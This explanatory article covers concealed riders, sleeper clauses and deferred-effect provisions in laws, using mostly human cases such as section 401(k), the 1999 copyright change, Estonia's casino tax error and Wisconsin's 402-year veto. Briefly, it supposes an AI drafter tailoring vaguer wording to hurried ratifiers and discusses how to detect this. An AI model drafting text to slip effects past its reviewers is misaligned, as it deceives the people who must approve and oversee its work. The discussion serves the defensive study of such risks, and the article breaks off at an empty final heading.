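# Concealed and Deferred-Effect Provisions in AI-Drafted Rule Changes

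## What concealed and deferred-effect provisions are

A concealed provision is a clause in a law, contract or other body of rules whose author knows it has an important effect and has worded or placed it so that the people who must approve the text are unlikely to notice that effect. A deferred-effect provision is a clause whose main effect begins well after approval, whether on a set date, when a condition is met, or through gradual change. A clause can be both. Both kinds are hard to catch because people regularly approve texts that somebody else wrote and understands better than they do.

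The gap may widen as AI systems take on the writing. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, adopted an act that ChatGPT had written, according to *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026). Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes a Vermont legislator who uses language models to write early drafts and check bill text. There is no confirmed case of an AI system planting a concealed provision in an enacted rule. The documented cases of hidden or overlooked clauses come from human drafters.

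### Terms

The drafter is the person or AI system that writes the text of a rule change. Richard Stanger, then a 28-year-old staff lawyer, was the main drafter of section 401(k) of the US tax code, the basis of most American workplace retirement saving (InvestmentNews, *You can thank or blame Richard Stanger for writing 401(k)*, 2014). The ratifier is whoever must approve the text before it becomes binding. Congress was the ratifier for section 401(k); for other rule changes, it may be an electorate or another body of people.

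In an invented example of a concealed provision, a drafter changes "shall hear appeals" to "may hear appeals" under the heading "Minor corrections", knowing that the appeals body wants to stop hearing them. A real example of a deferred-effect provision is a 1999 change to US copyright law that could not have harmed musicians before 2013. A combination effect is an effect that two or more clauses have together and none has alone. For example, if one clause lets a company share customer records with its partners, and another lets any firm register as a partner, together they let the company share those records with any firm that registers.

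A rider is a provision added to a measure on another subject so that it passes with that measure. A 2005 West Virginia bill, mainly about the size of parks and recreation boards, carried a rider making English the state's official language. Some riders are concealed, but ratifiers may also see a rider and accept it because they want the rest of the bill. The Minnesota Supreme Court distinguished these two problems in an 1875 ruling, quoted in a document at the Minnesota Legislative Reference Library. It said the state's rule of one subject per bill was meant to prevent the "fraudulent insertion" of unrelated matter and to stop people from bundling unlike measures to compel support for them.

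"Sleeper clause" is an informal name for a clause that attracts little notice when it passes and proves important later. A good example is Section 401(k), which took up 869 words of a large tax act in 1978. The official estimate was that it would have a "negligible effect" on revenue. InvestmentNews reported that by fiscal 2014, the tax break for plans of this general kind was costing the government an estimated $61.4 billion a year.

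### Missed effects and intended ones

Everyday words for these clauses tend to combine a claim about effect with a claim about purpose. The American Heritage Dictionary (2022) defines *joker* as a clause that looks innocuous until the harm is done, and that somebody includes in order to make a bill or contract "inoperative or oppressive." But the Oklahoma term *woolly-booger*, as A Way with Words describes it, means last-minute language with far-reaching impact, whatever anyone intended by it.

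It is better to ask separately whether ratifiers missed an important effect and whether anyone intended them to miss it. The text and the record of debate are often enough to answer the first question. The second requires evidence of intent, such as letters, earlier drafts or an admission, and often there is none. Because each answer can be yes or no, there are four possible cases.

| | Nobody intended ratifiers to miss the effect | Somebody intended ratifiers to miss the effect |
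|---|---|---|
| Ratifiers noticed it | An ordinary clause, which stands or falls on its merits | An attempt at concealment that failed |
| Ratifiers missed it | An accident, or an honest sleeper clause | A concealed provision that worked |

It is easy to find provisions whose existence or effects people missed without anyone trying to hide them. Daniel Halperin, a senior Treasury official in 1978, told InvestmentNews that nobody had discussed the possibility that section 401(k) would change the world. A drafting error in Estonia's gambling tax law is another example. On the available evidence, so is a 1970s measure on school busing that Congress re-enacted in spending bills for decades. When BuzzFeed News asked Tom Cole, a senior member of the committee responsible, about the measure, he said he was not familiar with it at all.

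Successful concealment is harder to establish. An Oklahoma legislator said in 2007 that a colleague had seen an opportunity to put a woolly-booger in the middle of a bill, and that "Nobody bothered to read it because it was a clean-up bill." Evidence of concealment is rarely more direct, but this is still one politician's account of another's motive. Writers sometimes infer intent from much weaker evidence. An opinion piece in The Hill called the insertion of a derivatives provision into an omnibus spending bill surreptitious, but acknowledged that nobody knew who had inserted it or why.

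The 1999 copyright change is the best-documented example of an effect that became clear while the motive stayed in dispute. Peters (2000), then head of the US Copyright Office, explained the background to a House subcommittee in *Sound Recordings as Works Made for Hire*. Authors who sign away their rights can end a grant made in or after 1978 once 35 years have passed, and then bargain again. The law allows this because nobody can know what a work is worth before it has been on the market. The right does not extend to a "work made for hire", of which the law treats the employer or commissioning company as the author. A commissioned work can have that status only if it falls into a category on a statutory list and the parties agree to it in writing. In November 1999 Congress added sound recordings to the list. *The “Work Made for Hire and Copyright Corrections Act of 2000”* (Jeweler, 2001)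 records that the addition was made under the heading "Technical Amendments", in an act about satellite television.

Artists objected, and the subcommittee held a hearing in May 2000. The transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *United States Copyright Office and Sound Recordings as Work Made for Hire* (2000), shows that members did not dispute the clause's wording but disagreed about whether it was added deliberately and whether it changed the law. Howard Coble, the chairman, denied that anyone had acted secretly. He said staff from both chambers had discussed the clause openly for days and nobody had objected. John Conyers said people had been seeking this change for years and doubted it was inadvertent. Coble and Howard Berman, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, remembered no such efforts. Rick Boucher said it might have been an accident, "but nonetheless, an important and substantive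 right has been removed." Bob Goodlatte, who had supported the clause, still thought it only clarified the law because, in his view, recordings already counted as contributions to collective works.

Berman had thought the change was technical, partly because record companies and artists both customarily registered recordings as works made for hire. He later concluded that the earlier law had been unclear, with credible arguments on each side. An amendment that adopts one side's reading takes something away from the other side, even if its supporters sincerely believe they are tidying up. So the staff in 1999 had seen the words but missed their effect. Peters likewise called the amendment substantive. Congress repealed it in October 2000, retroactive to the day of enactment, and told the courts to read the law as if neither the change nor the repeal had happened. It did not need to decide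 whether Coble or Conyers was right about motive.

"Ratifiers noticed" can also be ambiguous, because some ratifiers may notice a provision while others don't. When Congress renewed the USA PATRIOT Act in 2006, one clause let the Attorney General appoint interim US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors of their districts, indefinitely. Senator Arlen Specter denied a colleague's charge that the clause was "slipped into the PATRIOT Act in the dead of night" on his watch, and said he had discovered it only recently (Government Executive, *Senators weigh PATRIOT Act attorney provision*, 2007). Yet Senator Patrick Leahy told the Senate that his staff had objected to it during the final negotiations, "but to no avail" (Congressional Record, February 15, 2007). That May, a House speaker attributed the clause to political appointees at the Justice Department and said it had been "quietly and secretly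 slipped into" the text (Congressional Record, May 22, 2007). Whatever those appointees intended, some ratifiers had noticed the clause before it passed.

The word "intended" may not apply to an AI drafter. Rabanos and Spaić argue that ChatGPT generates legal text without any intention, and they doubt that bodies with many members have intentions in the way that individuals do. On a strict reading, every missed clause from such a system would be an accident unless a person had told it to hide something. That would be a poor way to sort the cases, because a system might still produce vaguer wording when it predicts a hurried reader than when it predicts a careful one, and ratifiers would have the same reason to worry. Investigators can instead use a functional test, checking whether the system represents the effect in its outputs or internal computations and whether its wording varies with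 how closely it expects people to read. They can do this without deciding whether a language model has a mind.

Accidents remain good evidence about how a deliberate provision would pass. Ratifiers respond to a text, a heading, a summary and a deadline, and these can be the same whether the drafter was careless or cunning. If a line under "Technical Amendments" got past conference staff by honest error in 1999, the same line would probably have got past them had somebody planted it. Accidents may even understate the danger, since a deliberate drafter can choose the spot where people look least. (On the other hand, a planted clause usually has a beneficiary, and a reader who asks who gains may find it.)

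Accidental cases cannot be used to estimate how often clauses are planted deliberately, because honest errors depend on haste and complexity, while planting depends on motive, opportunity and the fear of exposure. Counting known plants does not help much either, because a well-hidden clause that nobody has traced to its author looks like an accident or goes unnoticed.

### The setting in which the question is sharpest

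Suppose every person has a highly capable AI agent that negotiates, buys and plans for them. The person an agent acts for is its principal, and anyone else its actions affect is a non-principal. Agents that considered only their principals' interests would do a good deal of harm to everyone else, so people adopt shared rules to protect non-principals. For instance, an agent may not deceive non-principals or commit them to anything they have not accepted. The rules need amending as circumstances change, so AI systems draft amendments and people ratify them.

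An amendment might define "accepted" to include 48 hours of silence after notice to a person's own agent. Each ratifier may think of how convenient it would be for their agent to close a deal without chasing signatures. But each ratifier is the principal of one agent and a non-principal to all the others, so the same clause exposes them to every other agent's notices. Whether it does harm depends on what other rules require an agent to do when it receives a notice, and those rules may be in a clause that nobody is amending that year. If all agents follow the same rules, the change affects everyone at once.

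This setting is hypothetical because no such body of rules exists. The relevant evidence comes from legislatures, contracts and tests of current models. Applying it to drafters far more capable than their ratifiers is reasonable, but it is still conjecture.

### The path of a rule change

A rule change goes through six stages: instruction, drafting, review, ratification, commencement and application. A drafter or sponsor can hide an effect at several of these stages, and finding it takes much more effort after the vote.

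At the instruction stage, somebody decides what the change should do, and a private aim can enter before any text exists. Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Write Our Laws* describes political scientist Amy McKay's research on 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act that a Senate committee considered in 2009. She documented lobbyists' comments that went directly into amendments. Ratifiers who can see the instructions can compare them with the draft and ask about anything that nobody requested.

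Drafting offers the most ways to conceal a provision, such as through a definition, a cross-reference, an omission, a heading or a date. A side-by-side comparison of old and new law shows which words changed, but not always what the changes do. Asking the drafter helps only if the drafter knows. In 1966 Congress created the Department of Transportation with a bill that also empowered its Secretary to "develop and construct a civil supersonic transport". The Harvard Crimson (1966) reported that almost nobody in Congress noticed the phrase, even during a Senate debate of 40,000 words. The senator who helped to insert it and the committee lawyer who wrote it were both unsure what it meant.

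During review, staff, experts and opponents read the draft, using labels to decide which provisions to read closely. Labels such as "clean-up" and "technical" divert their attention equally well whether they are deliberately false or mistaken. Review is also the last stage at which a provision is easy to remove once someone discovers it. In 1999 Berman received a fax of a law firm's letter about the sound-recordings clause while the House was already debating the bill that contained it. The House adopted the bill half an hour later.

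Ratification exposes few concealed provisions, because ratifiers mostly vote on a whole text. At the House Judiciary Committee hearing, Berman described an earlier floor amendment that protected people's names from speculators in internet addresses. Celebrities had asked for it, and Berman said he would be "quite amazed" if five members of Congress had known what was happening. Nobody complained about the amendment, because the people it affected liked the result.

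Commencement is when the text becomes binding. *Understanding Federal Legislation* explains that a provision of US federal law takes effect on enactment unless a timing rule in the act sets a different time. A date or a condition can therefore delay an effect past the period that the people voting are considering. A reader can find such an effect by listing every timing rule and checking what will change on each date.

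Missed effects most often surface at application, when people, courts or agents use the rule on actual facts. Section 401(k) took effect in January 1980. Ted Benna, a benefits consultant, recalled in Time that he was redesigning a bank's retirement program on a Saturday that September when he realized what the section would allow. The discovery took a motivated reader with a particular client in mind, and it came some two years after the vote. The number of 401(k) plans rose from 17,000 in 1984 to about 513,000 in 2011. Capable AI agents might make the same kind of search on the day a rule takes effect, each on behalf of its own principal. They could also make it before the vote, if ratifiers asked them to and had reason to trust the answers.

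## Riders: unrelated provisions in a bill that must pass

A rider can pass through bundling, even when ratifiers know about it, or through concealment, which depends on their ignorance. Suppose a ratifier values a bill's main measure at +10, compared with having no bill, and values a rider at −3. If the ratifier can only accept or reject the whole text, they vote yes because the package is worth +7, and the rider's sponsor doesn't need to hide anything. If the rider is instead worth −12, the package is worth −2. A ratifier who understands it votes no, so the rider passes only if enough ratifiers miss it.

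Whether a sponsor needs to hide a rider depends on the circumstances. If rejecting the bill would mean a large tax rise or a government shutdown, the main measure may be worth +30 compared with that outcome, and even the −12 rider can pass openly. This is why sponsors like to attach riders to bills that must pass. But a ratifier who can strike out a single clause will remove the −3 rider and keep the full +10, so the sponsor has a reason to hide even the −3 rider.

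*Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (Gilbert, 2006) gives an example with ten legislators. Seven of them value measure A at +5 and measure B at −4. The other three form the committee that controls both measures, and they value A at +3 and B at +5. The committee puts A and B into one bill. If the seven cannot remove B, they vote for the package because it is worth +1 to each of them and no bill is worth 0, so B becomes law although seven of the ten oppose it. The combined bill yields a total of 31 across the ten legislators, while A alone would have yielded 44.

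The seven often cannot remove B. A legislature may debate a bill under a closed rule, which forbids amendments. Under looser rules, members still have to find the clause and spend time fighting it. Gilbert notes that state legislatures often give final approval to 30 or 40 percent of a session's bills in the last week. Some sponsors also act in secret. In 2004 an unknown lawmaker or staff member put a clause into a federal spending bill that would have let two committee chairmen see any American's tax returns. Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader, said he did not know who had done it.

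### Two clauses in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act

President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law of roughly 900 pages, on July 4, 2025. Two clauses in the bill surprised lawmakers who had voted for them, and one of those clauses was removed before the signing.

The first concerned gamblers, who could previously deduct all their losses from their winnings. Under the new text, which Front Office Sports quoted, the deduction "shall be equal to 90% of the amount of such losses". MS NOW repeated an example from the Washington Post, in which someone wins $1 million and loses $900,000 in a year. They have made $100,000 but can deduct only $810,000, so they pay tax on $190,000. A gambler who wins $100,000 and loses $100,000 owes tax on $10,000 despite breaking even.

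Three Republican members of the Senate Finance Committee, which was responsible for the tax parts of the bill, could not say where the limit had come from. Chuck Grassley said he did not know how it got in. John Cornyn said, "I'm not sure what it does." Thom Tillis, who voted against the bill, said he had been so focused on Medicaid that he wasn't looking for other reasons to oppose it. According to MS NOW, the committee had held no hearings on the bill and had largely skipped markup, when members go through a bill and amend it.

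A committee spokesperson offered an explanation for the change in NPR's *Making a living as a poker player is hard* (2025). Republicans were using reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate by simple majority. Under that procedure's Byrd rule, senators can object to provisions that have no effect on the budget. The spokesperson said the committee had to change the percentage to give the provision such an effect. Congressional and industry sources gave CNN a similar account in a story that KTVZ carried, saying that nobody had set out to target gamblers. Whoever changed the number must have known it would raise revenue, which Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation put at about $1.1 billion. But none of these accounts contains evidence that anyone tried to hide the change.

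The second clause, about 450 words in the House version of the bill, barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI. The House passed the bill by one vote on May 22, 2025. On June 3, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for it, wrote that she had not known about the clause and "would have voted NO if I had known this was in there" (quoted by the Washington Examiner and PolitiFact). MeriTalk reported that she repeated this two days later while presiding over a House Oversight Committee hearing, and said she had thought she was voting on "taxes, energy, and border security".

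Nobody can check what Greene knew in May, and a legislator with angry supporters may have reason to say she didn't know. If her account is true, though, the clause was her −12. The bill passed by one vote, so if she had read the clause, the bill would have failed in that form unless House leaders had found another vote. Others openly defended the clause. Caldwell (2025) reports in *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a reporter asked Speaker Mike Johnson on June 4, the day after Greene's post, whether he would take it out for her, and he suggested that it would stay. Some ratifiers therefore wanted the clause and at least one says she missed it, much as with the US attorneys clause of 2006.

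Troy Nehls, a Republican representative, reacted more mildly to the gambling limit. He objected to it but told NOTUS that he had "proudly voted" for the act, which he credited with preventing the largest tax hike in American history. Even with hindsight, the limit was only a −3 for him. Asking ratifiers whether they would have changed their vote can separate the clauses that had to be concealed to pass from those that only had to be attached to a popular bill, but only roughly, because ratifiers answer when they already know how voters have reacted.

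On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip out the AI moratorium (The Markup, 2025), but the gambling limit became law and took effect in 2026. Senator Ted Cruz told NPR that he knew of nobody in the Senate who opposed fixing the limit on the merits, but progress has been slow. In July 2025 Senator Catherine Cortez Masto failed to get unanimous consent for a quick repeal, and complained that Republicans wanted to weigh her bill down with "unrelated measures" (Deseret News, 2025). In January 2026 the House Rules Committee declined to advance a repeal amendment to a spending bill (Danzis, 2026, *New Effort to Restore Gambling Loss Tax Deduction Busts in House*). In September the Ways and Means Committee backed repeal 38–5 and attached it to a bill on cryptocurrency taxes (Tupikova, 2026, *House Committee Votes 38-5 to Restore the Full Gambling-Loss Deduction*).

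By November 2026 the full House had still not voted on the repeal. Its sponsor, Representative Dina Titus, was asking House leaders to attach it to must-pass legislation, according to This Week in Gambling's *Push to Pass FAIR BET Act Before End of Year*. Another rider was the most promising way to remove the clause, which had lasted 16 months with almost no defenders.

### Single-subject and germaneness rules

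The oldest response to riders is to forbid them. Forty-three US state constitutions have some form of single-subject rule, according to Briffault's *The Single-Subject Rule*. Nebraska's is typical: "No bill shall contain more than one subject", and the title must clearly express that subject. Gilbert traces the title requirement to a fraud in Georgia in 1795, when legislators passed an act whose title concerned payment of the state's troops but whose text transferred vast tracts of public land to private companies, and many politicians profited.

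These rules are especially useful against concealed provisions because someone can invoke them after a clause has passed unnoticed. In 2005, most West Virginia legislators did not realize that their parks bill contained the English-language rider until both houses had passed it. Governor Joe Manchin, who favored the policy, vetoed the bill because the state constitution limits a bill to one topic. Courts can invalidate a law on the same ground years later, though this sometimes has serious drawbacks. In 1999 the Illinois Supreme Court dismissed a gunrunning charge because the law behind it, a broad act against gangs, drugs and other problems, covered more than one subject.

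A germaneness rule applies earlier, while the bill can still be amended, and bars amendments unrelated to the bill. France's Constitutional Council has struck down unrelated amendments since 1985, and the Czech Constitutional Court has condemned "wild riders", amendments that use a bill to change an entirely different statute. But a rule about amendments doesn't cover a clause that was in the bill from the start, and drafters can widen a bill's scope by ending its title with a phrase such as "and for connected purposes". The Byrd rule is similar but tests a provision's budgetary effect instead of its topic. According to the committee, this rule, meant to keep extraneous matter out, led a drafter to create the gambling limit by turning a provision with no budgetary effect into a tax increase.

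Critics of single-subject rules usually object that nobody can say what a subject is. A California judge quoted in Gilbert's *Does Law Matter?* (2011) observed that "almost any two legislative measures" share a subject if one defines it abstractly enough. If judges can define the word as broadly or narrowly as they like, the rule may let them strike down laws they dislike. Gilbert tested this with ballot propositions. He used surveys to measure, independently of the judges, how many subjects each proposition contained, and then looked at how judges had voted. Going from the fewest subjects to the most raised the likelihood that a judge would find a violation by 78 percentage points. Judges' ideology also predicted their votes, especially on politically salient propositions and where the law was unclear.

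Marshfield (2026), in *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative*, reads the research more pessimistically, concluding that strict enforcement is "unpredictable and standardless" and that a judge's own policy preferences best predict the result. That is hard to reconcile with a 78-point effect. A fairer reading is that ordinary people and judges recognize extreme cases in much the same way, and that politics matters more in the middle cases, where a careful drafter would aim. Gilbert's test also concerned propositions put to voters, and it measured how judges apply the rule. It does not show whether legislatures bound by such a rule pass fewer riders, which is what a designer of rules would most want to know.

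### Honest bargains and on-topic clauses

A strict rule also blocks honest bargains. In another of Gilbert's examples, each of three legislators badly wants one policy (+20) and mildly dislikes the other two (−2 and −3). Every policy loses 2–1 on its own. Together they pass unanimously, and each legislator gains 15. The legislators could instead trade votes across three separate bills, but whoever gets their policy first might then break the promise. Putting everything in one bill protects the deal, and it also lets outsiders see what each side paid. (Such a trade can still do great harm to people who are not party to it. Gilbert changes the numbers so that two legislators gain 35 between them and the third loses 50.)

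Gilbert proposes that courts ignore topic, divide the bill into its working parts, and ask whether a majority would have voted for each part separately, assuming that legislators kept their promises to one another. He calls any part that fails this test a rider. The title must also give notice of what the bill contains. Gilbert admits that judges would have to guess at legislators' preferences. The best evidence also tends to come late. Cruz's remark and the 38–5 committee vote suggest that the gambling limit would fail the test, but both came after enactment.

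The gambling limit would probably have passed an ordinary single-subject test, at least as part of a tax bill, because it was a tax clause among other tax clauses. Gilbert gives a cruder example, in which somebody adds money for a corrupt builder to a bill on state highway construction. The most serious weakness of subject rules as a defense against concealment is that they catch only clauses that look unrelated to the bill, so a drafter can hide something in a clause that looks related. The lobbyists' amendments that McKay traced, for example, were health care provisions in a health care bill.

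Voters who ratify amendments directly face a similar choice. If a package of changes to the rules for AI agents combined a new protection for non-principals with the clause that treats 48 hours of silence as acceptance, they could ask to vote on each separately. Similarly, Marshfield recommends that courts divide citizen initiatives into separate ballot questions instead of striking them down whole. Separate questions would remove the −3 rider, along with any bargain that depended on both parts passing together. They would do little about a −12 clause that nobody had understood. Marshfield cites research that voters judge complicated measures well, including bundled ones, but only when a competitive campaign gives them simple and reliable cues. An opposing campaign can supply those cues only if someone in it has found the clause.

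### Time to read

A minimum reading period, a fixed interval between publication of the final text and the vote, gives people a chance to find a rider. It helps against a clause that passes only because ratifiers don't know about it. If they dislike a rider but will accept it, the reading period makes no difference, since they would vote for the package even after reading every word. Marjorie Taylor Greene complained of the problem this rule addresses, saying that members do not get the full text until very close to the vote, according to Latin Times' *Marjorie Taylor Greene Admits She Didn’t Read Trump Spending Bill*.

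The gambling limit suggests that time alone does little to help people notice a rider. The limit was in the text that the Finance Committee's chairman released on June 16, 2025, more than two weeks before Congress finished with the bill. Yet CT Mirror (2025) reported that it came to public attention only days before final passage, when professional gamblers and media figures began to talk about it. The American Gaming Association, the industry's trade group, had written to the committee in May asking Congress to keep the full deduction, so it knew which part of the tax code to watch. But the committee said it heard no concerns from gaming associations about the lower limit until after the bill had passed.

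Ratifiers' options after finding a clause matter as much as the time they have to look for it. Opponents of the AI moratorium had almost six weeks between the House vote and the Senate vote, and the Senate could remove a single clause without rejecting the bill. The gambling limit drew attention days before the July 4 deadline that Trump had set for Congress. A reading period followed by a yes-or-no vote on the whole text would still have left the limit's opponents to choose between accepting the limit and rejecting the bill.

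## Definitions, omissions and cross-references that change a rule

A rider is a separate clause, so a ratifier who finds one can ask for its removal. A drafter can also change a rule with a few words in a clause that plainly belongs in the bill, by redefining a term, dropping an item from a list, altering a cross-reference, or deleting words so that the rest takes on a new meaning. Much of the effect may then fall on other clauses, which nobody is amending and few people will reread.

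### How the four edits work

A definition applies wherever the defined term appears. In December 2025 Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, passed a gambling law, *Hasartmänguseaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (2025). Among dozens of other edits, it provided that gambling in a land-based venue is not "remote gambling". The separate Gambling Tax Act (*Hasartmängumaksu seadus*, published in the official gazette, Riigi Teataja) uses the same term to specify which games the state taxes. Changing the definition can therefore change how much tax a casino owes without any amendment to the tax act.

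A drafter can create an exemption without stating it by omitting a word. If a rule covers "cars, vans and motorcycles" and a drafter rewrites it as "cars and motorcycles", vans become exempt. Adding a word can have the same effect. Changing "vehicles" to "registered vehicles" exempts unregistered ones.

A cross-reference brings in a rule from somewhere else, usually by number. The Estonian law created a new kind of small lottery, and an older clause listed by number the games whose debts are "imperfect obligations", which a creditor cannot enforce in court. The Finance Committee added the new lottery's number to that clause because the rule would not otherwise have covered it, as the committee explained in its list of amendments, the Riigikogu's *Muudatusettepanekute loetelu hasartmänguseaduse, hasartmängumaksu seaduse, hasartmängumaksu seaduse muutmise seaduse ja kultuurkapitali seaduse*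 (2025).

Deletion can turn an exception into a general permission. Removing "in an emergency" from "an agent may sign for its principal in an emergency" allows the agent to sign at any time. Because every remaining word was in the original, the new sentence can look as though ratifiers have already accepted it.

### Estonia's untaxed casinos

Estonia taxed remote gambling at 6 percent, and the rate was due to rise to 7 percent in 2026. A bill would instead lower it in yearly steps to 4 percent by 2029, as ERR News reported in *Opposition politicians, ministry criticize gambling tax cut bill*. One clause of the Gambling Tax Act listed what the state taxes, including, as a single item, the takings from remote games of chance and games of skill. Another clause set the rate for that item.

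The new law set the 2026 rate at 5.5 percent of the "skill game" amount in that item. The Estonian text differed by one added word, *osavusmängu*. Online casino games are games of chance, so they were still on the list of taxable things but no longer had a tax rate. Because the omission was caused by adding a word, a reviewer looking for deleted words would have found none.

In ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup*, Tanel Tein, the legislator who led work on the bill, gave his account of how the word got there. The first three rows below are based on his account, and the last two on the published laws.

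| When | Stage | The word for "skill game" in the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Comment from the Finance Ministry | Added |
| November 2025 | Correction | Removed |
| November 2025 | Text for the second reading | Back again |
| December 3, 2025 | Law as passed | Present |
| February 10, 2026 | Repair law | Removed |

Someone found the mistake, or at least removed it, but it reappeared in the next version. A reviewer who stopped after checking the November correction would have believed the text was right, which is why the final text needs to be checked.

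Several groups had a chance to catch the word. The ministry commented on the bill, the Finance Committee reviewed it, and an adviser in the parliament's chancellery handled the draft. The full parliament approved it by 51 votes to 31, according to SoloAzar's *Estonia Slashes Online Gambling Tax* (2025), and the president signed it on December 18. But the finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, said it had skipped the usual rounds of approval because it was not a government bill. The committee also dropped two proposed clauses on suspending gambling permits because, it said, the bill's urgency left no time to analyze them properly.

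The same committee had caught the missing lottery reference, so these readers were not generally careless. But the bill put the tax rates for 2027, 2028 and 2029 together in one section and the 2026 rate in the next, which rewrote part of an amending law from 2023. Anyone who had compared the four rates side by side would have seen that only the 2026 rate had the extra word.

Aivar Kokk, an opposition member of the committee, alerted the public broadcaster in January. He said the issue had already come up in committee, according to SoloAzar's *Estonia Faces Revenue Loss After Tax Law Error Leaves Online Casinos Untaxed* (2026). If he was right, someone had noticed the problem before the vote, but the warning had no effect.

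This was an error. The later rates were correct, an earlier correction had removed the word, and Tein himself introduced the bill to repair it. The industry groups that stood to gain said they were willing to go on paying (Focus Gaming News, *Estonia to fix accidental elimination of gambling tax*, 2026). Some politicians still hinted that it might not have been an accident. The memorandum to a later bill to repeal the whole tax cut, the Riigikogu's *Hasartmängumaksu seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seadus eelnõu seletuskiri* (2026), said the mistake had "allegedly" been accidental and blamed lobbying for the tax cut itself. The suspicion was understandable because the error had obvious beneficiaries, but an accident can have beneficiaries too, so this does not prove that somebody planted the word.

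Tein and Ligi each blamed the other's side. The chancellery dismissed the adviser, although its director said the error was not the only reason (SBC News, *Estonia iGaming hub plans hit roadblock as long-serving adviser dismissed*).

The repair law, the Riigikogu's *Hasartmängumaksu seaduse muutmise seadus* (2026), deleted the one word effective March 1. Estonian law normally requires six months between the passage of a tax change and its start. The memorandum to the repair bill, the Riigikogu's *Seletuskiri hasartmängumaksu seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnõu juurde* (2026), argued that correcting a technical error justified moving faster, but the change still applied only to the future. Online casinos therefore owed no tax on their games of chance for January and February. ERR News' *Casinos voluntarily pay €500,000 in donations after tax error* reports that the ministry put the loss at about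 €4 million, or €2 million a month, out of €27 million expected for the year. The casinos' €500,000 had to be donations because, the ministry said, nobody could pay a tax that had no legal basis.

### Wisconsin's 402-year school funding provision

Wisconsin's constitution lets the governor approve a spending bill "in whole or in part", and governors have long used this partial veto to delete words from inside sentences. The 2023 budget let school districts raise their revenue by a further $325 per pupil, without a local referendum, in "the 2023–24 school year and the 2024–25 school year". Governor Tony Evers kept "2023–" from the first date and "24" and "25" from the second, and struck out everything between them. The provision then applied "in 2023–2425", for 402 years instead of two.

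Evers was open about the change, and his veto message named the year 2425. The case still shows how deleting text can create a rule that ratifiers never considered. The legislature had voted on the two-year version before he edited the text. Legislators could have overridden him with a supermajority. The Senate voted to override, but the Assembly never held a vote.

The legislature also had some warning. *Petition for an Original Action* (Rosenow and Kane, 2024), the court filing that challenged the veto on behalf of two taxpayers, points out that an earlier governor, Scott Walker, had turned "December 31, 2018" into "December 3018" by the same method. A legislature that knows an editor can delete but not add can check in advance whether deletions could give a sentence an unwelcome meaning. Writing "for two school years only" would have made this sentence harder to extend.

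In *Lemieux v. Evers* (2025), four of the Wisconsin Supreme Court's seven justices rejected both of the taxpayers' arguments. The first was that 402 years cannot be "part" of two years. The court had once reasoned that $250,000 is part of $350,000, but in that case a governor had crossed out one sum of money and written in a smaller one. For deletions, its precedents required the remaining text to be a "complete, entire, and workable law" on a related subject, but set no limit on how far the policy could change.

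The taxpayers' other argument relied on a 1990 constitutional amendment, which says the governor may not "create a new word by rejecting individual letters". They argued that this also prohibited making new numbers out of digits. The majority disagreed because a number written as "10" rather than "ten" contains no letters, and the amendment mentioned neither digits nor numbers.

An omission from the 1990 amendment thus decided a case in 2025. The petition quotes a brief that the state's Legislative Reference Bureau prepared for the 1990 referendum. The brief defined the "pick-a-letter veto" as striking letters to form a new word "or digits to form a new number". A voter who read that definition could reasonably have believed that the amendment would stop both, but its text stopped only the striking of letters. An explanation that makes a clause sound broader than it is can mislead ratifiers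 even when everyone involved is honest.

Justice Brian Hagedorn, dissenting, complained that the court treated a bill as "a set of alphanumeric ingredients" for the governor to use. The majority in effect left the remedy to others, suggesting new legislation, more careful drafting or another constitutional amendment. In November 2026 voters narrowly approved an amendment, with 50.7 percent in favor, according to Isthmus' *2-1 count on constitutional referendums* (2026). It bars a governor from using the partial veto to create or increase a tax or fee, or to authorize either. This is a better kind of rule than the one from 1990 because it prohibits a result, whichever characters a governor strikes. But its wording would apparently still let a governor delete digits to lengthen a provision unrelated to taxes or fees.

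### Conkling's claim about the word "person"

Evers announced his purpose, and the Estonian drafts suggest a mistake. Evidence of intent is usually thinner after some years, and the people who describe a hidden intent may benefit from doing so. In 1882 Roscoe Conkling, a former senator, represented the Southern Pacific railroad before the US Supreme Court. The railroad wanted the protection of the Fourteenth Amendment, which the states had ratified in 1868 to secure the rights of formerly enslaved people. The amendment promises equal protection of the laws to any "person". Conkling had served on the committee that drafted it and, according to an essay at Bunk, a history website, was the committee's last surviving member.

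Roscoe Conkling told the justices that an early draft of the Fourteenth Amendment had protected "citizens", and that the drafting committee had changed the word to "person" to cover corporations, which the law often treated as persons. His evidence, which Winkler (2018) describes in *We the Corporations*, was an unpublished journal of the committee's meetings. If his account was true, the drafters had concealed a highly consequential benefit for business in a civil rights amendment by choosing a word with a second, legal meaning.

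Historians later examined the journal and found that it was genuine but did not support Conkling. According to History News Network, it showed that the wording of the equal-protection clause had never changed from "citizen" to "person". Historians have also found no sign that the public ratification debates or the states' conventions dealt with the rights of corporations. Conkling had an obvious reason to tell the story, since his client needed it. In 1927 the historians Charles and Mary Beard told much the same story as an accusation, claiming that the drafters had planted the word "person" to serve business.

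Atkinson (2025), in *The Northern Man and His Corporations, the Southern Man and His Slaves*, argues that scholars were too quick to call the whole theory "fanciful". She finds that John Bingham, the amendment's main drafter, had corporations in mind when he included the "privileges and immunities" of citizens. Conkling relied on a different phrase, so this finding does not support his account of the change from "citizens" to "person". It does suggest that he was partly right about what at least one drafter was thinking.

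A record of drafts could refute Conkling because he had made a specific claim about a change of wording. It could have done little to prove or disprove that a drafter privately hoped courts would read "person" broadly, since that hope required no change to the text. Whether any drafter had that hope mattered less to the people bound by the amendment than it does to historians, because courts came to treat corporations as persons under it anyway.

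### What a comparison of old and new text shows

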